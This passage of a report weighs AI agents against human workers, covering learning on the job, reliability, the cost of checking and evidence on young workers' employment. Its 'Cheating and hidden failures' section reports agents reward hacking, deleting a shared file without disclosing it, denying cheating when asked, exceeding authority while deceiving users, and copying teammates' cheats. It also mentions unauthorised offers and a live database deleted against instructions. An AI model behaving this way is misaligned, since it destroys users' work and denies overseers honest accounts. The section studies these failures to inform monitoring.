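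The standard behind the checks could have been wrong, but human reviewers rated 501 of 562 as fair. The agent could also have learned from the advertiser's contract, which was in its files, that the sales manager had to agree first. The models seem to make similar mistakes about what an employee may decide alone, so having one review another's work would leave many of these mistakes in place.

### The argument about learning on the job

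Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, argued in a 2025 essay that language models cannot yet replace workers mainly because they do not get better at a job by doing it, as people do. A model might start out better than the average new employee, but it does not improve over the following months. A human editor learns what an audience likes, thinks about what went wrong last time and picks up many small efficiencies. A model's user can rewrite the instructions, but the model itself stays the same.

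Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom leaves after the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes without having practised. Patel thought nobody would learn the instrument this way, however good the notes became.

Some of the evidence from CoworkerBench fits his argument. In the study, 54 professionals did the same workdays, with and without an AI assistant. Those who worked alone met only 39.6% of the checks. On average, the agents outperformed the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 on organisational checks other than discretion, where the two were about equal. However, the professionals, though experienced, were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time. A comparison with someone in their second year there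 might have come out very differently.

One reply to Patel, in line with Aschenbrenner's earlier proposal, is that a model can read what an employee would have learned. A model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once, and the largest windows now hold about a million tokens. When the record of the work grows too long, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, a step developers call compaction.

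Larger windows do not help every model. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test in which models repeatedly play an obscure board game, compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower at 250,000 tokens, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher. For three other models, the difference was under five points. A model that has the material also may not use it well. On DAYJOB, the evidence about the share price and the patient's neck pain is already in the folder, and the difficulty is recognising that it matters.

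Another reply is that models can keep notes and consult them later, as people do. Patel expected this to work for software, which is mostly text, but doubted that written summaries could hold the less explicit things people learn in other work. EBR-bench was designed to test roughly this kind of learning. In the game, the player explores a wilderness, builds a deck of cards and tries to reach 21 objectives, which the player must first discover. A model plays ten times and can save what it learns in notes, but only the last two games count. Epoch AI then compares the result with how the same model does when it plays only two games and has to do well immediately.

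In July 2026, this practice either made no measurable difference to the score or lowered it. An outside audit found that the models' notes filled up with irrelevant anecdotes and uncorrected contradictions. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives with practice than without it in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. Models now also play about as well as people. GPT-6 Astra's average score was above the median human player's, and it occasionally did as well as the best.

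So Patel's claim that models do not improve with practice is no longer entirely true, because they now learn something from experience even though their parameters stay the same. It is less clear how much they can learn this way. An experienced person needs two to four hours for one game, so ten games correspond to about a week of full-time work, far short of the months over which employees improve. Epoch AI also tried 18 games, but gave up the longer runs in September because they cost much more and added little. The rules of the game also stay the same, whereas notes about a company can go out of date. If the lab changed its rule about comparing training runs and an agent failed to correct its notes, it would keep making the same mistake.

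The remaining reply is that developers could retrain the model on records of its work, so that what it learned becomes part of the model. A developer could collect the work of thousands of agents at different firms, select the successful attempts and train the next version on them. Every copy would then have experience that no single employee could accumulate. EBR-bench and the simulated companies do not test this, because the model stays fixed throughout.

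In an office, though, it is often unclear which attempts succeeded. If a developer used a model to grade the two days on which GPT-6.2 Astra made unauthorised offers, the grader would probably approve the offers, and training would make such offers more likely. People could do the grading instead, but they would need to know each firm's rules. A firm might also refuse to let the developer train a model on its records if competitors use the same model. It could pay for a separately trained copy, but that copy would have to be retrained or replaced whenever a better general model came out.

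Models can take over some of a firm's work without learning on the job there. Ho's attempts in February used models such as Claude Opus 4.5, and by October Epoch had Fable 5.1, which could already make Epoch's basic charts. Each release gives an employer a more capable system, but the new model has only the information about the firm that somebody has written down for it.

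## Reliability and the cost of checking

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how much work they can do without a person. Suppose each processes 90% of a firm's invoices correctly. One gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong and all the others right, so the firm can give the foreign-currency invoices to a person and leave the rest to the agent. The other makes mistakes at random, so somebody has to check every invoice.

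Whether an employer can remove the person also depends on what a mistake costs and whether anyone notices it in time.

### How errors add up over a long task

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If any wrong step ruins the result, and the agent gets each step right with probability s regardless of earlier steps, its chance of completing an n-step task is sⁿ.

| Success at each step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
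|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Small differences in accuracy at each step greatly change how often an agent completes long tasks. To complete 99% of its 20-step tasks, it would have to get about 99.95% of steps right.

Real agents often do better than this because they correct some of their errors. An agent that gets 95% of steps right, but notices and fixes four out of five mistakes, leaves an error in 1% of steps, so it would complete 82% of 20-step tasks instead of 36%. The agents that translated Bun could recover from 16,000 compiler errors because the compiler identified each one.

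Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads a brief may get most of the steps wrong, while one that understands it gets nearly all of them right. For the same average accuracy, clustering makes an agent more likely to complete a whole task but makes repeated attempts less useful. If an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three attempts is right 97% of the time, but if it makes the same mistake on every attempt, the figure stays at 90%. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026), which examines how file formats affect models' work with documents, points out that repeating a run reproduces an error when the format itself causes it. Converting the files to a more dependable format first reduced such errors by 18% to 49%, depending on the measure.

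Errors that nobody notices can accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on editing documents from 52 fields, including computer code and music notation. After 20 interactions, even the best models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were rare and severe, rather than an even loss of about 1.4% per interaction, so a person who checked one edit in twenty could easily have seen nothing wrong. Newer models probably do less damage.

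### Four dimensions of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions drawn from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measures them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Success or failure, the actions it takes, their order, and the resources it uses |
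| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Faulty tools, different data formats, and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Can it tell when it is likely to fail? | How well its stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | How often it breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

To measure an agent's consistency, the researchers run each task five times and calculate (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Five successes give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails a task is perfectly consistent. With enough runs, the agent that gets only foreign invoices wrong would score 1, and the one that makes random mistakes would score 0.64.

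Predictability involves calibration and discrimination. A calibrated agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks for which it reports 90% confidence. A discriminating agent reports higher confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 90% confidence for every invoice and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the wrong ones.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The tests were GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web research and files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. Over those 24 months, overall reliability rose only slightly, while success rates rose much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and very little on GAIA.

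All the models were inconsistent, and smaller ones were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but some were sensitive to the wording of a request, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Recent models also broke fewer rules, and their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

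Part of the flat trend may come from how the researchers measure consistency. If a new model succeeds three times out of five at a task that older models never completed, consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04, even though the new model is more capable. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, so consistency could rise quickly as success rates approach 100%. The lower score still reflects a problem for employers, because they can give a task that an agent never completes straight to a person, but they have to check every attempt if the agent succeeds three times out of five.

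The study used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and the newest models it tested were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Today's leading models may be more reliable.

### When it pays to delegate

Suppose a person can do a task at a cost of H. The firm can instead pay A for an agent to attempt it and C for a person to check the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If the checker catches every failure, and a person then does the task from the beginning, the expected cost of delegating is

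A + C + (1 − p)H

This is less than H when

p > (A + C)/H

If H is $600, A is $50 and C is $100, each attempt costs $150 and each success saves $600. Delegation therefore saves money when the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time, so even an agent that fails on most attempts can be worth using. The threshold is much higher when checking takes nearly as long as the work. In the earlier example of a tax return that takes two and a half hours to prepare and two hours to review, the agent would have to succeed more than 80% of the time.

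Now suppose that the checker misses 10% of failures, and that each missed failure costs the firm $5,000. The average failure then costs 0.9 × $600 + 0.1 × $5,000 = $1,040, so delegation pays when

$150 + (1 − p) × $1,040 < $600

The threshold rises from 25% to about 57%, even though the checker still catches nine failures out of ten. The table gives the expected cost per task; a person working alone costs $600. The last column assumes that nobody checks the work and every failure costs $5,000.

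| Agent's success rate | Checker catches every failure | Checker misses 10% of failures | Nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $600 | $930 | $3,800 |
| 57% | $408 | $597 | $2,200 |
| 75% | $300 | $410 | $1,300 |
| 90% | $210 | $254 | $550 |
| 95% | $180 | $202 | $300 |
| 99% | $156 | $160 | $100 |

At a success rate of 90%, an unchecked agent is slightly cheaper than a person, but an agent with a checker costs less than half as much as either. Removing the imperfect checker saves money only when the agent succeeds more than about 97.5% of the time. At success rates between 57% and 97.5%, the firm should give the agent every task of this kind and pay somebody to check all of them. If a missed failure cost $50,000, removing the checker would save money only at success rates above about 99.8%.

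This calculation makes agents look worse than they are because it treats the person's own work as perfect. If people also made an unnoticed $5,000 mistake on 2% of these tasks, human work would cost $700 per task with those mistakes included, and the threshold for delegation would fall from 57% to about 51%.

A firm can also save money by checking only some of the work, if the agent's confidence helps identify likely failures. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100, and the firm checks the 30 it is least confident about. If those 30 include nine of the ten failures, the average cost falls from $254 to about $224 per task. If the agent's confidence is no better than chance, the 30 would include only about three failures, and the cost would rise to about $461. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' confidence only weakly distinguished successes from failures on GAIA, which is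 a practical obstacle to reducing the number of checks.

Choosing a cheaper model often saves less than it appears to. In the example with missed failures, cutting the agent's cost from $50 to $5 would not be worth it if its success rate fell by more than about four percentage points. A weak agent can also do damage. In the simulated customer projects of Yang and colleagues, the score included a charge for the staff time the agent took up, and a score below zero meant that the customer would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored below zero on 5 of 95 projects, GPT-6 Astra on 18, and the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on 79.

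### GDPval's estimate of reviewing and redoing work

Patwardhan and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for GDPval. On the 220 published tasks, experts took an average of 404 minutes per task, time that the researchers valued at $361. Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes and cost $86. The computing for GPT-5 cost less than a dollar, so the threshold was about 24%, close to that in the simplest example above.

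The researchers assumed that an expert reviews the model's work and redoes the task unless the model's version is better than a human expert's. The table shows how many times cheaper this is than having an expert do the task without AI. A figure below 1 means using the model costs more.

| Model | Share of comparisons won | Without any review | One attempt, then an expert redoes it | Repeated attempts before an expert redoes it |
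|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-5 by itself was 474 times cheaper than an expert. With reviewing and redoing the work included, the savings were about 15% of the cost and 11% of the time. GPT-4o succeeded so rarely that trying it first would have wasted money.

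The figures for repeated attempts are calculated as if each new attempt had the same chance of success as the last, which is too optimistic if the model keeps making the same mistake. But Patwardhan and colleagues think their method penalises the models, because an expert would improve the instructions after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

The standard for success affects the savings more. At most about 18% of GPT-5's deliverables were unfit for use. If an employer had redone only those, using the model would have been about 2.4 times cheaper than using an expert, instead of 1.18 times.

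Even a model that always succeeded would cut costs only 4.2-fold if an expert still spent 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable. As models approach that limit, a firm gains less from better work and more from checking less of it.

Reviewing the work was probably easier for GDPval's graders than it would be in a firm, because they could compare it with an expert's version, whereas an employer would have only the model's. Without that comparison, a reviewer might need more time or miss more mistakes. The estimate also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. About 3% of the GPT-5 deliverables that lost to the expert's were catastrophic, or at most 1.8% of all its work. If reviewers missed one in ten of those, and each one missed cost the firm $30,000, the losses would cancel the entire saving of about $54 per task.

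### Cheating and hidden failures

Some failures are hard to notice because the agent passes the check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and details of the method.

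| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence intervals are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan's scenarios presumably give agents an opportunity to cheat, in which case the rates in everyday work would be lower. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

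In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Whoever assigned the task would see that the space was free. The other team would discover the loss later, perhaps in the middle of its own work.

Hidden failures like this cost more than visible ones. If an agent delivers an empty file, the firm loses a few minutes and pays for another attempt. If it delivers a plausible picture that doesn't match the 3D model, as GPT-5.5 did with the bathroom, a builder may act on it before anyone finds the mistake. Hidden failures also make good work more expensive, because a checker who can't recognise bad work at a glance has to examine everything closely.

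A model that succeeds more often can therefore cost more per task if its failures are harder to notice. In the earlier example, an agent that succeeded 57% of the time cost $597 per task when the checker missed 10% of its failures. If a new model succeeded 80% of the time but the checker missed half of its failures, the cost would rise to $710. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a similar warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect, so the harm could grow even if they don't cheat more often.

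Asking an agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them cheated. Most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). To find the cheating, AISI had another AI model read the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions. AISI warns that this monitor may have missed some cases.

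Reading these records still seems to be one of the better safeguards. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* describes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived people, and five in which its actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its records, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. Many firms may not monitor their agents this way, and doing so adds to the cost of checking.

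Checks by several agents are not necessarily independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with 20,111 agents and showed some of them a teammate's cheat before they did the task. When the record showed that the cheat had worked, 94% of the agents cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it. A firm that catches a cheat should therefore also remove it from the records that other agents read.

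### Work that can tolerate today's error rates

Today's agents are most useful where people can check the work much faster than they could do it. Software with thorough tests is the clearest case. Rabanser and colleagues say that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. A basic chart made from known data is also quick to check. An agent that succeeds 60% or 70% of the time can save money on such work, but a person still has to check the results.

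Agents can work without individual checks when each mistake is cheap. Suppose a customer service worker costs $5 per request, an agent costs $0.50, and a wrong refund costs $50. The unchecked agent is cheaper once it gets more than 91% of requests right. The company can limit its losses by sending larger refunds to a person, and it can check a small sample to see whether the error rate is rising. Even higher error rates are acceptable for drafts and advertising ideas, because somebody will pick out the good ones anyway.

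Far fewer errors are acceptable in financial statements, medical decisions and changes to live databases. Mistakes in this work can be damaging and hard to notice, and a proper check may take nearly as long as doing the task. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. An agent can prepare such work for an expert, but it can't replace the expert at today's error rates.

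Firms can make some of this work more tolerant of errors without waiting for better models. If an agent works on a copy of the database and a person approves each change to the original, the firm can discard a deletion that would otherwise have been disastrous. This can make an unreliable agent profitable, but the firm has to redesign the work around the agent, which it would not have to do for a general human substitute.

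## What has happened to output and employment where models are used

An agent can speed up a task without reducing the number of people a firm employs. The faster task first has to lead to more finished work, which may not happen if the next step is slow. If output per worker does rise, the firm can either produce more or employ fewer people. The best evidence on output comes from software, where programmers' work leaves detailed records. The evidence on employment comes mostly from payrolls and hiring records.

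### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by pull requests, which are sets of changes submitted for inclusion in a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

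The researchers estimated how much of this AI had caused by comparing the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The comparison misses any benefit that reached everyone at once, such as automated reviewers, so they put the full effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two other methods, which compare users only with developers who had not yet started, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

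The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet their public target. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in newer code but only 12% in code from before 2022, and the 12% could have been due to chance. Older programs probably contain more of the unwritten context that agents handle poorly, but the newer ones also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the difference.

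Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, and the company kept up by having people review a smaller share of them. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI systems reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that quality did not collapse, but this measure misses faults that nobody has found yet.

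The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number and pull requests per active developer to 2.09 times, so the number of people submitting code rose by about half. Some of the added people may have been managers who had written little code before. At the higher output per developer, the company could have produced the earlier number of pull requests with fewer than half the developers, but it evidently wanted more software.

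This company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and was keen to use them, so He et al. regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry. It spent up to $856 per developer a month on Claude Code, far less than the $2,400 worth of AI that the median OpenAI researcher uses a day.

### From written code to released software

A pull request is only part of a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the gains from AI tools extend towards finished products, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with developers who seemed not to use AI at the time could have been misleading, because many of those developers might have been using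 it privately.

The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
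| Releases (numbered versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work still needed to review the code and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review and release it.

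The measures at both ends of the table are inexact. Agents may write more lines than a job needs, which exaggerates the gain, while counting releases understates it because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with two. The researchers also checked whether people used more software. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in three of the four marketplaces they studied, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The extra applications may be poor, or users may need time to find them. These figures exclude software that firms write for themselves, which already has users if it is useful.

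Developers chose whether to use these tools, so the most productive ones may have adopted them first. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) provides a partial check on this. It analyses trials in which three companies gave autocomplete to randomly chosen developers. Across 4,867 developers, autocomplete raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, plus or minus about 20 percentage points. The 40% increase in commits that Demirer and colleagues found for autocomplete is within that range. Their estimates for agents have no equivalent check.

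### How often people hand over the whole task

By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the software company were labelled as written by AI, but developers still chose much of what to build and were responsible for it.

On GitHub, most of the gain in commits came from tools that assist developers as they work. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%, and agents that work alongside a developer brought the total increase to 140%. Agents that work alone added only another 40 points, but they were the newest tools and had had less time to spread.

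Delegation is probably rarer in most other work, where many firms have yet to see any benefit from AI. Genre and Parpais (2026) report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms between February and April. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, mainly in support functions, but only 31% of those users, or about one in five of all firms that size, had already seen productivity gains. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years and no significant fall in their own prices. If they are right about prices, customers will have little reason to buy more, and the firms will have less reason to keep everyone whose work AI has made faster.

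### Young workers in the United States

The best-known evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up.

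Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, while in the other three groups it rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, compared with 110 if those jobs had kept pace with the rest. This is the study's 19% gap, up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

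The gap is hard to see in total employment because it affects few people. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses a similar sample, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in 2022. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so a shortfall of 21 workers per 100 is roughly 0.9% of all jobs in the sample. Total employment at these firms grew 6% over the period, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 4%.

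The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones. Base pay hardly differed between the groups, although the data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that it is a mistake to blame AI for these patterns. One alternative explanation is the rise in interest rates, which began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Another is that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result changed little when they excluded technology firms or, separately, all computer occupations. They also adjusted their comparison of the most and least exposed fifths of occupations to account for other explanations.

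| Adjustment | How far young workers' employment growth fell short in the most exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 points |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| How much of the work people can do from home | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, though the measure dates from before 2020 and may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work. Education explains much more. After all three adjustments, 8 points remain, which could be due to chance. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would reduce hiring in graduate jobs with or without AI. But AI may also be good at the textbook knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data are not enough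 to tell which explanation is right, so AI could account for most of the gap or very little of it.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in them rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. A return to normal explains the first 13 points of the fall but not the other 17, most of which came after ChatGPT was released.

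Cohere's *AI Future of Work Evidence Gap* points out that widely used exposure scores depend on one model's abilities, an American list of occupations, and a division of jobs into separate tasks. The division into tasks is a serious weakness when predicting whether AI can do a job. It matters less for the Stanford result, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar patterns with five other measures.

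A bigger problem is that, from 2022 to 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the payroll sample but only 2.2 points in the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey. The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew in the national survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference. But some young people may have found similar work at employers outside the payroll sample, so the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole country.

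Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not is a more direct test than comparing occupations, but the results conflict. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found the same pattern by age, but the pattern was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment at American firms that adopted AI fell sharply relative to firms that did not. Neither study is decisive, because firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways.

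### France and Canada

French data show a similar fall in hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29.

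Bergeaud and colleagues also found that fewer contracts were ending, so this does not mean there were 75,000 fewer jobs. If a firm has 100 employees and 20 leave each year, it has to hire 20 people to stay the same size. If only 15 leave, it hires 15, and its hiring falls by 25% while its size stays the same. A young person looking for a first job is still worse off, because there are fewer vacancies.

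The French researchers found no significant difference in total employment between firms that reported intensive AI use and other firms. This counts against large-scale replacement so far, but it does not rule out smaller losses, because growing firms may be more likely to invest in AI, and their growth could hide jobs lost to AI.

Remote work is a rival explanation in France too. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs to how easily the work can be done remotely, and argues that such work is also easier to automate. Firms may be hiring fewer juniors because juniors are hard to train remotely or because AI can do the work juniors used to do, and either cause would reduce hiring in the same occupations.

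Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics's *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier paper from the agency, *Tendances de l'emploi au Canada à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2026), lists other influences on the Canadian labour market, including the pandemic, population growth from immigration, and trade tensions with the United States. Any of these could affect young people in every kind of job.

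Hiring has also slowed across the US economy. A general slowdown hurts young people most because they need a first job, but it does not by itself explain why exposed occupations did worse than others. It could contribute indirectly, because graduates enter the exposed occupations at 22 or later and so depend more on hiring at that age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by looking at jobs that rarely require a degree, and found a similar gap between exposed occupations and others.

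### Why hiring can fall without automation

Suppose a firm has ten accountants and a fixed amount of work, and an AI assistant makes each of them 25% faster. The accountants still do every task themselves, so this is augmentation, but the firm now needs only eight, so when two leave, it does not replace them. If an agent had taken over a fifth of the work, the firm would also need eight accountants, and its payroll records would look the same.

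An employer can also automate much of a job and still want more people to do the rest. At the software company, AI came to write most of the code while the number of people submitting code rose.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on what people in each occupation ask Claude to do, separating conversations in which people delegate a task from those in which they work on it with the model. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where delegation was common, but showed no similar decline where collaboration was common. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaboration. This is the best evidence in these studies that AI is replacing some junior work. But the data cover only one company's model, and the occupations may differ in other ways. A delegated task, such as writing a summary, may also be a very small part of the job.

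Companies' own explanations for job cuts are less reliable. According to the French Treasury's review, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026), the first layoffs that employers attributed to AI were concentrated in finance and computing, where exposure is high. But DG Trésor warns that employers sometimes use AI as a pretext for layoffs with other causes. A firm that hired too many people has a reason to cite AI instead, because that makes it look efficient.

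Payroll data through June 2026 don't show employers replacing experienced staff or more people losing existing jobs. Both would be likely if employers already had a general substitute for human workers, because they would have little reason to stop at cutting junior hiring. However, the models have improved a great deal since June, as their Remote Labor Index scores show. The software company took ten months to double its pull requests, even with unlimited budgets and a deadline, so the newest models' effects on employment may not appear in payroll data until well into 2027.

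## Why partial and full substitution have different economic effects

Reviewing code and preparing releases held back the gains from AI tools on GitHub. These are bottleneck tasks, which still need a person and limit how much output rises when AI takes over other tasks. Economists also call them weak links.

Bottlenecks can limit a whole economy in the same way. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. The user still has to decide what to compute and what to do with the answer. An AI system that could do nearly everything else might have a far smaller economic effect than one that could also make those decisions.

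### An economy with two kinds of work

Suppose an economy produces everything from two kinds of work: X, which AI can do, and L, which only people can do. Economists often write total output Y as

Y = (αX^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between X and L. If σ is close to zero, the economy needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is very large, either can almost fully replace the other. Let X and L both start at 1, so Y is also 1, and set α at 0.4, so X earns 40% of all income at the start.

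Now let X grow while L stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (0.4/X + 0.6)

As X grows, 0.4/X shrinks towards zero but the 0.6 stays, so output can never exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times its starting level. If σ is 0.8, ρ is −0.25 and the limit is 0.6^(−4), or about 7.7, times the starting level. At σ = 1 the formula becomes X^0.4 × L^0.6, and for this and all higher values of σ, output can grow without limit as X grows.

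| | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | X without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| σ = 0.8 | 2.16 | 3.59 | 4.93 | 7.7 |
| σ = 1 | 2.51 | 6.31 | 15.8 | No cap |
| σ = 2 | 3.48 | 21.2 | 176 | No cap |
| AI also does L, which grows as fast as X | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No cap |

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, ten times as much AI work raises output by 56%, and a further hundredfold increase adds almost nothing. AI work could soon be very plentiful. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If the elasticity is low, further growth in output would then depend on whether the agents can do more kinds of work.

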